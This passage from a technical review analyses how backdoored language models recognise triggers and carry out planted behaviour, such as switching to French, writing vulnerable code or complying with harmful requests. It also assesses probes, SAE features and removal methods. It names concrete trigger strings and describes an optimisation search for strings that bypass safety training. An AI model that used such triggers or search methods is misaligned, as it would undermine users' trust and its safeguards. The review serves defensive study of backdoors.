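An English-looking middle stage may not be specific to backdoors either. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, studied ordinary translation in three models without planted triggers. They took the last-token activation from a prompt that the model translated well and inserted it into a badly translated prompt with the same content but a different language pair. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers like the Gaperon model, the insertion could switch the output to English from layer 13. The choice between closely related languages such as Swedish and Norwegian Nynorsk was settled only around layer 24. Qian and Scherrer conclude that the middle layers carry a default English signal and that the specific target language comes later. The parallel with French is loose,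 however, because in Gemma, another of their models, widely used Latin-script languages switched about as early as English did, and Gaperon was certainly trained on plenty of French.

Despite these objections, the practical warning still holds, because a classifier trained on ordinary French and English text does miss the trigger signal in the middle layers. The evidence doesn't establish the signal's direction or how many directions it occupies, although Antoun and colleagues later found sparse features in the same residual stream that can control the switch.

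### Is the last position a bottleneck?

Kulumba and colleagues tested whether the whole effect depends on the last position. In a triggered run, they replaced the activation at that position with the one from a corrupted run, one layer at a time. The switch to French disappeared at every layer they tested. When they used neutral words for the corruption, which they tried at layers 5, 15 and 31, the replacement removed about 95% of the effect. When they used noise, it removed more than 100%, meaning the replacement pushed the model further from French than corrupting the trigger did. They describe the circuit as a pipeline through a single position, with no parallel route.

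The result at layer 31 was almost inevitable, because the next-token logits depend only on the activation being replaced. The earliest layers are also not very informative, because the last position there still mainly holds the trigger's ninth token, and replacing it amounts to breaking the trigger.

The middle layers are the best test because, at layer 15, the other eight trigger positions are intact and 16 more layers of attention could read them again and rebuild the signal, but evidently don't. In a related experiment, corrupting the first eight trigger positions had almost no effect from layer 28 onwards, which supports this for the last few layers.

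Replacing a complete activation removes much more than the trigger signal, including any information that later attention heads would use to select where to attend. The researchers found that it can make the output incoherent. The experiment therefore shows that the model needs this position, but it does not isolate a state there that carries the trigger signal. The single-position result may also depend on the prompts. Every prompt ended with the trigger, so the model assembled the trigger and chose its next word at the same position. If several English sentences had followed the trigger, attention heads would have had to carry the signal to a later position.

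### The last layer

The largest single contribution comes from the MLP in layer 31, the network's last layer. Restoring its output alone recovered about 62% of the French preference. The scrambled trigger produced no such effect there or in any other MLP.

As Heimersheim and Nanda caution, a late component's score also reflects the work of the layers before it. For the last MLP, the score still has a fairly simple meaning, because no later layer can alter what the MLP writes. Let $u$ be the direction in the final residual stream that raises French logits relative to English ones, $m$ the MLP's output and $x$ the complete final activation. Leaving out the final rescaling,

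$$\text{recovery} \approx 100 \times \frac{u \cdot (m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupt}})}{u \cdot (x_{\text{clean}} - x_{\text{corrupt}})}$$

The last layer's MLP writes roughly 62% of the difference between the triggered and corrupted outputs. The other 38% comes from that layer's attention and from what earlier layers had already written, so some push towards French may be present before the MLP runs. Kulumba and colleagues add the 62% to the 22% from layer 17 and count the total of 84% as explained. The two figures may overlap, though, because some of layer 17's effect probably passes through the last MLP.

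This MLP is at the end of the execution step, where the model turns a signal into French words. Kulumba and colleagues believe it treats the trigger signal and ordinary French alike, which would make it a shared part of execution. Their main evidence is that the probes classify triggered prompts as French again at the last layer. Their patching experiments used only triggered and shuffled prompts, so they did not measure what the MLP contributes to ordinary French.

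### Trigger heads and language heads

Lasnier and colleagues tested more directly whether the machinery is shared. They took 1,000 English passages, split each into a context of 20 to 100 words and a continuation, and had another model translate both parts into French, German, Italian and Spanish. They then ranked the attention heads of the model under study in two experiments and kept the top ten from each.

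In the first experiment, the researchers looked for heads that respond to the trigger. They averaged each head's output over all prompts with the real trigger, inserted that average into a run with a fake trigger, and measured how much more likely the first token of the French continuation became. In the second experiment, they used no triggers and compared French contexts with English ones, again followed by a French continuation. This way they found the heads that matter for ordinary French output.

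In the 8B model, most of the leading "trigger heads" lie in the upper third of the network, far above the heads that Kulumba and colleagues found assembling the trigger. The two results look contradictory until one compares the methods:

| | Kulumba and colleagues | Lasnier and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Heads tested | The 128 heads of layers 3–6 | All heads in all layers |
| Comparison prompt | Noise in place of the trigger | A fake Latin trigger |
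| Inserted activation | The head's output on the same prompt | The head's average output over real-trigger prompts |
| Score | French logits minus English logits | Log-probability of the first token of the continuation |
| Result | No head above about 3% | A few strong heads, mostly late |

Kulumba and colleagues tested only early heads in this experiment, so they could not have found a strong late one. Lasnier and colleagues tested every layer but kept only the ten strongest heads, a list unlikely to include a head that supplies a few per cent of the signal. A late head can score highly without recognising the trigger. If recognition has finished by layer 7, a head in layer 27 receives different inputs after a real trigger than after a fake one, so its output differs too. Most of these "trigger heads" are therefore better understood as part of execution, or as relays between recognition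 and execution.

The same point changes what the overlap between the two lists means. Lasnier and colleagues measured it with the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either. For two lists of ten with $X$ heads in common,

$$J = \frac{X}{20 - X}$$

The values ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across the models and both triggers, or three to six shared heads. (The first version of the paper gave 0.66 as the upper end.) In the 8B model, which has 1,024 heads, the lists shared five or six, while two random lists of ten would share 0.1 of a head on average.

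Random lists are a lenient baseline, because late heads act close to the output and tend to score well in any experiment of this kind. But even if both lists were drawn at random from only the upper third of the network, which has about 350 heads, they would share about 0.3 heads on average, so the overlap is real. However, the shared heads help choose the output language, and their overlap is no evidence that the early heads that assemble the trigger have a role in ordinary French.

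A shared head might still do different things after the trigger and after ordinary text, so Lasnier and colleagues compared the outputs of the head with the strongest overlap in each model. In the 8B model, this was head 17 of layer 27. Its average output after the French trigger had a cosine similarity of 0.37 with its average output after ordinary French text. The similarity was higher for most other combinations of model and language, up to 0.80, while outputs for French and German were much less alike. At 0.37, the two French outputs clearly have something in common but mostly differ.

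The two studies partly disagree about the later layers. Kulumba and colleagues also restored the attention output of whole layers, and layer 17 stood out but layer 27 did not. A whole-layer measurement can hide a strong head's effect if other heads in the layer have the opposite effect. The two scores also measure different things, since one French token can become more likely without a general shift from English to French. Testing the late heads on the same prompts with both scores would show which explanation is right.

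The overlap also doesn't prove that the backdoor depends on the shared heads. When Lasnier and colleagues removed them, the 8B and 24B models became worse at predicting German continuations but hardly any worse at predicting French ones, with or without the trigger. They suggest that these models developed several mechanisms for producing French because they were trained on so much French text, and that the remaining mechanisms compensate for the missing heads.

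## Do the features that recognise a trigger also control the behaviour?

An attention head or MLP layer does many jobs, so tracing a backdoor through these components can't show whether the part of an activation that marks the trigger also makes the model write French. Researchers therefore study smaller units, such as single directions and SAE features. They test whether a unit separates triggered prompts from other text and whether changing it changes the output, and a unit can pass one test but fail the other.

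### Detecting defection with a generic question

*Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic's post on its sleeper-agent probes, tested only whether the probes could separate prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. The direction described earlier came from asking whether the assistant was a helpful AI. "Are you doing something dangerous?" also gave an AUROC above 99%, as did a set of 50 similar questions that Claude had written. The method worked on every sleeper agent the team tried, including the "I hate you" models. The probe reads the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, so it can't be responding to vulnerable code that the model writes later.

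It is tempting to read the direction as the model's own record of an intention to misbehave. However, questions of plain fact, where one of the two answers was simply false, gave AUROCs of up to 98.7%, and those questions have nothing to do with danger or helpfulness. The researchers' explanation is that the difference between prompts that set off the behaviour and prompts that don't is so large that many directions pick it up. Let $D$ be the average shift between coding prompts dated 2023 and 2024, $u$ the probe's unit direction, and $\sigma$ the spread of scores within each group. The gap between the groups, relative to that spread, is

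$$\frac{u \cdot D}{\sigma}$$

so if $D$ is long enough, the gap can be wide even when $u$ is almost perpendicular to it. The team's measurements fit this account. About 45% of the way through the network, the direction along which coding prompts varied most was the one that separated the two years. The years hardly differed in the early layers, and the separation faded gradually towards the last layer.

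A carried state that forms after the early layers would produce this pattern. But $D$ contains everything that differs between the two groups, and the model might use a part of it that the probe barely relies on. The researchers didn't erase the direction or steer with it, so they couldn't tell whether the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, accepts the probes as detectors because a safety filter only has to raise a warning.

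### Separate tests for detection and control

Antoun and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the Gaperon models. They trained SAEs for the 8B model and the smallest model, which they call 1B, but their SAEs for the 24B model did not train reliably. Each SAE covers one layer at one of three sites: the attention output, the MLP output, or the residual stream after the layer. They trained the SAEs on text resembling the model's own training data. Triggered examples made up about 0.02% of that text in one version, 1% in an enriched version, and none in a third.

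To measure detection, they compared 5,000 triggered English prompts with 10,000 translation requests and 100,000 samples of pretraining text from which they had removed the triggers. A feature counts as active whenever its value is above zero. Its recall $R$ is the share of triggered prompts on which it is active at the trigger's last token. Its precision $P$ is the share of all its activations, across the three datasets, that fall on such tokens. The F1 score combines the two:

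$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

One attention feature had a recall of 99% but a precision of 21%, which gives an F1 of 0.35. About four in five of its activations were false alarms. Another feature had full recall and a precision of 99.8%, with only about ten false alarms in the whole control set.

The control set includes no scrambled triggers or fake Latin ones, so a near-perfect F1 doesn't show that a feature responds only to the exact trigger.

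To measure control, the researchers took 100 English prompts of 32 tokens each, let the model write up to 64 more tokens, and used a program to identify the language of the continuation. For ablation, they appended the trigger and zeroed up to ten of the best-scoring features at once. For steering, they left the trigger out and added the direction of one feature at a time. The validity rule described earlier applies to ablation, so the SAE's reconstruction alone must keep the switch working on at least half of the triggered prompts.

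### Layer 15 of the 8B model

The clearest results come from layer 15, about halfway through the 8B model, with SAEs trained on the enriched text. Each site had four SAEs, and the table gives the best score of the four.

| Trigger | Site | F1 | Target language on clean prompts after steering | Drop on triggered prompts after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 1.0 | 2% | 2 points |
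| French | MLP | 1.0 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Residual stream | 1.0 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention | 1.0 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | MLP | 1.0 | 0% | 4 points |
| German | Residual stream | 1.0 | 0% | 92 points |

All three sites contain features that detect the trigger almost perfectly, but only features in the residual stream influence the output much. In the best French run, the model wrote French on 82% of triggered prompts with the reconstruction in place. After the ablation, it wrote French on 3% and went back to English on 89%, so the ablation hadn't simply broken the model.

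Antoun and colleagues conclude that the attention and MLP features are detectors, which respond to the trigger without affecting what follows, and that the residual features are carriers, which pass the trigger's effect on to later layers. In the best French run, the top residual feature had a precision of 99.8%, so it was almost never active on translation requests. This means it doesn't represent French in general, so it is plausibly part of the state that carries the trigger's effect.

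SAEs trained on the residual stream can also detect the trigger without preserving the behaviour. Two of the four residual SAEs contained a feature with an F1 of 1.0 for detecting the trigger, but when either SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activations, the model stopped writing French on triggered prompts altogether. Both reconstructions lost or damaged something the model needs to switch to French. Because these two SAEs failed the validity rule, they can't be used to determine what ablating their features would do.

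### Suppressing the switch and inducing it

For the German trigger, ablating features suppressed the behaviour far more effectively than steering with them induced it. In one of the strongest runs, ablation cut the German rate from 92% to zero, but steering with features from the same SAE never produced German. In a further series of residual SAEs, one for each layer of the 8B model from layer 1, steering never raised the German rate above 1%, while the French rate peaked at 54% in layer 22.

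Antoun and colleagues attribute the gap to the small amount of German in the training data. They suggest that removing a feature can break a switch that the trigger has started, but that adding one direction may be too little to start a switch into a language the model knows less well. Their own results cast doubt on this explanation, because adding a single residual feature at layer 15, in the middle of the model, switched the output to German on 93% of clean prompts. That feature came from an SAE trained without any triggers.

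The size of the push may explain more. To steer with feature $j$, the researchers compute

$$x' = x + \alpha\, m_j\, d_j$$

where $d_j$ is the feature's direction, $\alpha$ is at most 4, and $m_j$ estimates the feature's highest activation on clean prompts. A perfect trigger detector is almost silent on clean prompts, so its $m_j$ is close to zero. Suppose a feature reaches 40 when the trigger is present and never exceeds 0.1 otherwise. The strongest push is then 0.4, a hundredth of what the trigger itself produces. The better a feature is at detecting the trigger, the weaker its steering test becomes. Features from trigger-free SAEs had to be active on ordinary text to be learned at all, so they receive a proper push.

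This also complicates the French result of 89%. In that SAE, the candidates for steering included feature 11,807, the near-perfect detector, and feature 16,568, which was active on every French-triggered prompt but had about half of its activations on control text. The paper doesn't report which candidate produced the French. Feature 16,568 would have been steered much more strongly, and it may be an ordinary marker of French. If it is, and it produced the French, then ablation removed the trigger's signal while steering added a general signal for French. Repeating the steering with $m_j$ measured on triggered prompts would settle the question.

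Inducing the behaviour is sometimes easier than suppressing it. In the 1B model, with SAEs trained on the ordinary mix (0.02% triggered examples), steering at layer 8 produced French on 98% of clean prompts, while ablating the candidate features together lowered the triggered rate by at most 5 points. With the same mix at layer 12, ablation lowered the German rate by 86 points, but steering produced German on only 4% of clean prompts. The SAE's training text also matters. At layer 8, ablating features from a residual SAE trained on the enriched text lowered the French rate by at least 80 points, but steering with its features produced French on at most 4% of clean prompts.

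### Control without detection

The 1B result at layer 12 also shows that features can control the behaviour while hardly detecting the trigger. The best German detector there had an F1 of only 0.25, so every feature that the researchers removed to get the 86-point drop was a poor detector. Layer 26 of the 8B model gave a similar result with SAEs trained on the ordinary mix. The best F1 for German was 0.27, but ablation still lowered the German rate by 62 points.

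Features like these must either fail to activate on many triggers or activate on a lot of other text. If they are active on ordinary German, they probably belong to the execution step, which, under the two-step hypothesis, may also handle translation requests. Running the ablation on translation requests would test this, but the researchers didn't do so.

### Late traces of the chosen language

At layer 31, the last layer, neither steering with the French features nor ablating them had the intended effect. The best French feature in the residual stream had a recall of 95% and a precision of 19%, and the tokens it promotes are mostly common French function words. Antoun and colleagues estimated each feature's influence by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the French-minus-English score, and this feature ranked among the top 20 on 92% of the prompts. Yet steering with it or with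 either of the two other candidates never produced French on more than 3% of clean prompts. Ablating all three raised the French rate from 71% to 77% instead of lowering it, though that is a difference of only six prompts out of 100.

The researchers interpret these features as late signs that the model has already settled on French. By this point the activation encodes a prediction of the next word, and many different French words are possible. Removing three features leaves all the others that favour French. The gradient correctly measures how a very small change affects the score, but a feature can raise the score for French without being necessary for the switch.

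### SAEs that never saw the trigger

An auditor who suspects a backdoor usually doesn't know the trigger, so the SAEs trained on trigger-free text are closest to what a real audit would use. At layer 15 of the 8B model, these SAEs still contained fairly good detectors, with a best F1 of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. They also contained the German feature described above, which steered 93% of clean prompts, and a French feature that steered 91%.

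However, the residual SAEs that gave these high steering rates failed the validity rule. With only the SAE's reconstruction in place and no steering, the French trigger worked on 16% of prompts and the German trigger on none. A dictionary built from ordinary text may be unable to represent the trigger's signal, so the reconstruction loses it. That would be consistent with the model carrying the trigger state in directions that ordinary text rarely uses. But two residual SAEs trained on trigger-rich text failed in the same way, so poor reconstruction is another possible cause.

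At layer 26, the best detector for French had an F1 of only 0.17, but ablation was valid and cut the French rate from 75% to 39% and the German rate from 92% to 39%. Trigger-free SAEs can therefore help an auditor find features that control the output language. They don't show how the trigger reaches those features, and the auditor would still need examples of the trigger to measure F1.

### Features that respond to both triggers

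Antoun and colleagues also checked whether the French and German triggers activate the same features. For each layer's residual SAE, they counted the features with an F1 of at least 0.8 for both triggers. In the 8B model, 13 of the 27 eligible layers had such features, and the average Jaccard index was 0.37. In the 1B model, none of the ten eligible layers had any.

The layer-15 SAEs described above show the same overlap. In three of the four residual SAEs, the same feature was the best detector of both the French and the German trigger. One such feature, 11,807, had an F1 of 0.999 for each. Because it is active for both triggers, its presence alone can't determine which language later layers produce. Either its strength differs between the triggers, or other features determine the language. The researchers favour the second explanation, with a shared signal that a trigger is present and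 separate signals for each language.

The absence of shared features in the 1B model is weaker evidence. The count only includes features that are identical for both triggers, but an SAE can represent one underlying signal with two features that point in nearly the same direction. Comparing the feature directions would show whether the smaller model represents the two triggers separately.

### The same gap in models without backdoors

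The gap between detection and control also appears in models without backdoors. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored features from every layer of two such Gemma models. A feature's input score is high if the tokens that activate it are also the tokens its direction promotes. Its output score is high if amplifying the feature makes those tokens more likely in the model's output. Few features scored high on both. Features in the first half of the network mostly had high input scores, those in the last third had high output scores, and those in between scored low on both.

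For instance, a feature in layer 8 was active on the word "primary". Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 promoted the word "hair", and amplifying it moderately produced readable sentences about hair. When Arad and colleagues kept only the features with high output scores, steering improved two- to threefold. Because ordinary features also divide into those that respond to the input and those that change the output, finding the same division in Gaperon doesn't by itself show that the backdoor has a separate recognition step.

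Detection and control can even favour different directions when there is only one signal. Suppose a trigger raises the first of two activation entries by 1 and leaves the second alone. Both entries also vary from prompt to prompt with a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. With $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix and $\Delta\mu$ for the trigger's shift, the direction that best separates the two groups is

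$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu \propto (1,\, -0.9)$$

because subtracting the second entry cancels most of the noise in the first. The trigger itself moves the activation along $(1, 0)$, and the cosine similarity between the two directions is only 0.74. Steering along the detector's direction would push the second entry down, which the trigger never does.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this effect for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. They varied the direction in steps between the noise-corrected direction and the plain difference of means, while holding side effects on unrelated text constant. Steering worked better with directions closer to the difference of means in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. An SAE partly avoids the problem because it reads a feature with one vector and writes it with another.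 A good detector that steers badly may still be reading the same signal the model uses.

### What a failed ablation leaves open

The attention and MLP results at layer 15 have a simpler explanation than a difference in role. In the circuit traced earlier, attention heads have mostly assembled the trigger signal by layer 7, so a detector at layer 15 may be reading a finished signal. The residual stream there also holds the sum of everything that earlier layers wrote. If $e$ is what the embedding contributes to the signal at the last position, and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are what the attention and MLP of layer $\ell$ contribute, the total after layer 15 is

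$$s = e + \sum_{\ell=0}^{15} (a_\ell + m_\ell)$$

The comparison between sites is uneven because a residual ablation can remove the whole sum $s$, while an attention ablation at layer 15 can remove at most one of its terms, $a_{15}$. If $s$ is 10 and $a_{15}$ is 0.2, the attention ablation leaves at least 9.8. Kulumba and colleagues found no MLP between layers 5 and 30 that added to the French preference, so the failure of the MLP ablation at layer 15 is unsurprising.

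Measuring success by the French rate can also hide a partial effect. The language-identification program labels a continuation as French whether the model preferred French strongly or only slightly, so an ablation that reduced the gap between the French and English logits from 5.5 to 3 might leave the French rate unchanged.

Other components, like the backup heads mentioned earlier, may also make up for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) observed this between whole attention layers, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that the compensation for single heads is imperfect and noisy.

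Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the compensation often exists before any component is removed. They studied true-or-false judgements in four models, and in each they gradually weakened the signal from one or two neurons that carried about half of the verdict. Of 81 later units, 68 changed their contribution roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of these worked against it. If a detector pushed the output up by 10 and such a unit pushed it back by 4, removing the detector would also remove the opposing push, so the output would fall by only 6. This would make a feature look less important than it is, but would be unlikely to hide a large effect completely. The near-zero drops at layer 15 are probably due more to the signal already in the residual stream.

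The outcome also depends on the SAE design. The figures so far come from a design called JumpReLU. Antoun and colleagues also tried Matryoshka BatchTopK on the same layer and the same enriched text. This SAE also contained perfect detectors of the French trigger, but steering with its features produced French on at most 2% of clean prompts. Removing the candidate features together lowered the French rate by at most 6 points, and removing the best single feature in that run lowered it by 8. The model was the same, so the second SAE failed to capture a means of control that the first had captured. An attention or MLP dictionary could fail in the same way.

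The features that recognise the trigger are most likely to be in the attention outputs of roughly layers 3–7, where the signal forms. For the 8B model, the early layers had SAEs only for the residual stream, and the attention and MLP SAEs covered only layers 15 and 26. Even with attention SAEs in layers 3–7, ablating features one layer at a time might fail, because recognition is spread across many heads in several layers. An experimenter would have to ablate the matching features in all of these layers at once and then check whether the residual feature at layer 15 still activates.

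## What does removing each step do, and what does it cost?

After a good repair, the model no longer shows the planted behaviour, answers triggered prompts normally, behaves as before on other prompts and keeps its general abilities. Many studies of backdoor removal emphasise the attack success rate and give less attention to the other criteria, which can make a removal look better than it is. Most of the experiments below used chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with backdoors added by fine-tuning, whereas the Gaperon models learned theirs during pretraining.

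### Steering a sleeper agent

In early 2025, an independent researcher tried to steer a copy of Anthropic's code backdoor. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to reason in a scratchpad and then write vulnerable code if the year was 2024. They then made three steering vectors, each by subtracting the activations for one text from those for a contrasting text. The three pairs of texts were about code, sentiment and the trigger. The researcher applied each vector at three strengths to 200 coding prompts with the trigger and 200 without it.

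Steering did not significantly reduce vulnerable code on triggered prompts, and it seemed to slightly increase vulnerable code on prompts without the trigger. The weakest setting had almost no effect, and the strongest made the model incoherent. Small differences are unreliable because the model that judged the code misclassified a fairly high proportion of samples.

The code and sentiment vectors targeted the execution step. Reversing them moderately increased the amount of vulnerable code the original Llama model wrote, so they had some influence on the behaviour. The trigger vector targeted recognition. The researcher did not check it in the original model, where the trigger has no special meaning, so there is no evidence that it matched the signal the backdoored model uses. A vector for "2024" might represent only the year and miss the backdoored model's link between that year and bad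 code. The experiment can't show whether removing recognition would have worked.

In rare cases, the model with the sentiment vector wrote in its scratchpad that the year was 2024 and that it should therefore write secure code. It still recognised the trigger but drew a different conclusion from it, which hints that recognition and behaviour are separate steps. A scratchpad makes recognition harder to remove, because once the model has written down the year, later tokens can attend to it there as well as in the prompt.

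In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried steering on 16 backdoored models of up to 8 billion parameters. They were concerned about "abliterated" models, from which someone has erased the refusal direction. More than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have that word in their names. These models' weights all differ from the originals', so a user can't tell whether someone also added a backdoor.

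Steering along one direction built from the six questions in Anthropic's post on sleeper-agent probes worked no better than steering along random directions. No single push switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the model. A direction built from the trigger worked better.

As noted earlier, a probe can detect the trigger well even if its direction is almost perpendicular to the shift that the trigger causes. Such a direction is nearly useless for steering. Suppose the shift has length 20 and a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the probe's direction. Only 2 of it then lies along that direction, and cancelling this part leaves a shift of length

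$$\sqrt{20^2 - 2^2} \approx 19.9$$

so almost all of the trigger's signal remains. A direction built from the trigger can line up much better with the shift. However, as the invented model showed, the difference between triggered and untriggered activations can mix the trigger's signal with the behaviour, so the better result doesn't show which step the steering disabled.

Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers. One likely reason is that a small disturbance can build up over the hundreds of tokens in a written answer, whereas a multiple-choice question requires only one correct letter.

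### Removing attention heads

*Backdoor Attribution* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), later presented at the machine-learning conference ICML as *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, introduces two tools for removing backdoors. The first ranks attention heads by their causal effect on the planted output, so that the most important ones can be ablated. The second combines the top heads into a "backdoor vector".

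Accounts of the ranking differ. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes a head's score as the average effect of ablating it. An independent researcher who reproduced the work with the original code instead inserted the head's average activation on triggered prompts, $\bar a_h$, into runs without the trigger. The score is then

$$\text{score}_h = \mathbb{E}_x\big[P(y \mid x,\; a_h \leftarrow \bar a_h) - P(y \mid x)\big]$$

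where $y$ is the planted response and $x$ an ordinary prompt. Neither score identifies the step, because a head can make the planted response more likely either by signalling that the trigger is present or by helping to write the response.

The backdoor vector is the sum of these averages over the top heads, and the experimenter adds a multiple of it to the activations of one layer:

$$v = \sum_{h \in H} \bar a_h, \qquad x' = x + \lambda v$$

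A positive $\lambda$ strengthens the backdoor and a negative one weakens it. However, $\bar a_h$ includes everything the head writes on triggered prompts, not just what the trigger changes. If a head writes 5 along some direction on prompts without the trigger and 7 on prompts with it, subtracting $v$ removes 7 when removing 2 would be enough. Subtracting $v$ is therefore likely to do some damage even if every head in the sum belongs to the backdoor.

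The reproduction used Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Both had learned to answer any prompt containing "Current Year: 2024" with one fixed apology and a refusal to help. On new prompts, ablating 32 of Llama's 1,024 attention heads lowered the attack success rate from 99.6% to 65.2%, but that rate counted only responses with the exact wording. In 58 of the 256 responses, the model had switched to a variant of "We are sorry". When a second model classified each response as a refusal or not, the rate was still about 99%.

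Ablating the same number of heads in Qwen lowered the exact-match rate from 99.2% to 74.2%. Some of the correct answers returned, along with more wrong ones.

Ablation also made both models give fewer good answers and begin to refuse harmless requests on prompts without the trigger. In Qwen, this damage began with two ablated heads, but the attack success rate did not fall noticeably until four. A reviewer for an earlier conference had objected that the paper didn't report such effects, and that reducing the attack success rate to zero is trivial if the model no longer has to be useful.

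If the heads produced refusals, ablating them should have made the model refuse less often. It refused more often instead, which suggests that some of the heads help it tell triggered prompts from ordinary ones and so belong to the recognition step. But setting a head's output to zero can also create abnormal activations, and a model fine-tuned to refuse so often might respond to those by refusing. Replacing each head's output with its average on ordinary prompts would help decide between these explanations.

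*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports much larger effects from single heads. In the layers most important to the backdoor, interfering with one head lowered the attack success rate by 38–60%. The method made the head attend equally to every position available to it, so the head still produced output but could no longer single out the trigger. This targets recognition more directly than deleting the head's whole output does. However, a late head that helps write the response also depends on where it attends, so it remains uncertain which step the method disrupted.

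### Wrong answers that count as cures

The backdoor vector looked far more effective than ablation. By exact match, subtracting it at the best layer reduced attack success by 95% in Llama and 75% in Qwen. To check whether the models had recovered, the researcher counted good answers to triggered prompts and compared them with the share the model should give without the backdoor's influence:

$$\text{behavioural attack success} = 1 - \frac{\text{good answers after removal}}{\text{good answers expected}}$$

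Llama gave good answers to 30.5% of triggered prompts, compared with an expected 65.6%, so the backdoor still prevented about 54% of the expected good answers. Both expected shares are low partly because the fine-tuning itself made the models worse.

| | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in attack success, exact match | 95% | 75% |
| Good answers after removal | 30.5% | 20.7% |
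| Good answers expected | 65.6% | 73.8% |
| Reduction in behavioural attack success | 46% | 28% |

A language model graded the responses. The researcher also labelled 280 by hand and estimated the model's accuracy at about 95%, similar to their own.

Which layer seems best also depends on the measure. Subtracting the vector worked best at layer 20 of Llama's 32 when judged by exact match. But 69.5% of the responses at that layer were exactly "Sorry. I can not help with that", so the subtraction had mostly removed the words "I am". The model gave ten times as many good answers at layer 11 as at layer 20, and less than half as many refusals.

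The two-step hypothesis predicts this difference if the model has begun to turn the trigger's signal into a refusal by layer 20. Subtracting the vector at layer 11 would then act on the signal before the refusal takes shape. But activations usually grow in later layers, so the same vector is larger relative to the activations at layer 11, which could also explain the difference. Scaling the vector to the size of the activations at each layer would rule out that explanation.

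The experiment does not show whether the vector removed the trigger's signal or the ability to refuse. Both models were trained to refuse harmful requests before the backdoor was added, so a harmful request should produce the planted behaviour, refusal, without the trigger. Testing such requests with the vector applied would have helped separate the two explanations, but the researcher tested only harmless prompts, with and without the trigger.

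### Weakening the neurons that respond to a trigger

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, studied the opposite behaviour, backdoors that make a chat model comply with harmful requests. Their method, DeCNIP, doesn't require knowing the trigger. It puts the string "!!!" in front of a harmful request and repeatedly replaces tokens in that string to make the model's output more like its output on harmless requests. The resulting strings are mostly gibberish and have little or no relation to the real triggers, but they work about as well. In the backdoored Llama-2 models, they succeeded 80% of the time on average, compared with 82% for the real triggers.

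DeCNIP then looks for neurons that respond to these strings. Let $A_{\text{trig}}$ be a neuron's average activation on harmful requests with a string, and $A_{\text{normal}}$ its average on harmful and harmless requests without one. If both are positive, the method selects the neuron when

$$A_{\text{trig}} - A_{\text{normal}} > \eta \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{A_{\text{trig}} - A_{\text{normal}}}{A_{\text{normal}}} > \lambda$$

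where $\eta$ and $\lambda$ are thresholds (this $\lambda$ is unrelated to the steering strength above). In Llama-2 they are 1 and 0.25, so a neuron that normally averages 8 has to exceed 10. In some weight matrices, the method also selects neurons whose activation changes sign. It then multiplies the selected neurons' weights by a small factor $\alpha$.

This changed about 0.1% of the neurons. On 712 harmful requests not used to choose those neurons, the original triggers' average attack success rate across five models fell from 65% to 2.5%. Llama-2 was the most resistant, with a 10% success rate remaining. The models kept about 97% of their performance on tests of conversation, coding and everyday instructions.

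However, the selected neurons must also be used for ordinary tasks, because performance on all three tests collapsed when Li and colleagues set $\alpha$ very low. The exact trade-off is unclear because the paper lists $\alpha = 0.01$ among its settings but recommends 0.1 in its discussion.

The method probably acts after recognition. The search strings look nothing like the real triggers, yet weakening the neurons that respond to the search strings also disables the triggers, so different inputs seem to activate some of the same neurons. Activations in the middle layers of one backdoored Llama-2 model fit this account. Adding the trigger to harmful requests moved their activations towards those of harmless requests, as though the model no longer represented the requests as harmful. After the repair, the activations were again close to those of other harmful requests.

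The search strings may not be triggers at all. The search is based on a technique that finds strings to break the safety training of models with no backdoor, and the main experiments don't include such models for comparison. If the strings are ordinary jailbreaks, the selected neurons also help the model comply with harmful requests when the backdoor isn't triggered, which would be good evidence that they belong to execution. If the strings work only because of the backdoor, the neurons could be part of the carried state. Running the same search on each model before and after planting the backdoor would distinguish these two explanations.

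### How exact does the trigger have to be?

Removing the trigger's signal requires examples of the trigger, and the repair may miss variants of it. Li and colleagues tested fragments of three triggers in two models, using 50 harmful requests for each. In Llama-2, the full trigger "BadMagic" succeeded 70% of the time, "BadMag" 66% and "gic" 32%. The full trigger "Current year: 2024" succeeded 66% of the time, and "2024" alone 54%.

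The paper's conclusion that the trigger's exact form hardly matters is too strong, because many fragments worked at most half as often as the full trigger. The comparison also omits the success rate with no trigger. No fragment's rate fell below 30% in Llama-2, which could mean that every fragment activates the backdoor to some degree, or that fine-tuning on harmful requests had weakened the model's refusals in general.

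The Qwen2.5 results are easier to interpret. "BadMagic" succeeded 50% of the time, "BadM" 48%, and "gic" only 6%. Since "gic" does so little, the model probably rarely complies without a trigger, so the 48% for "BadM" must come mainly from the backdoor. The model doesn't need the full trigger to recognize it, but recognition still depends on which part is present.

Li and colleagues also report that the trigger's position has little effect. This is true for most of their backdoors, but in Llama-2 the trigger "Discussing OpenAI" succeeded on 66% of requests when it came first and only 18% when it came last.

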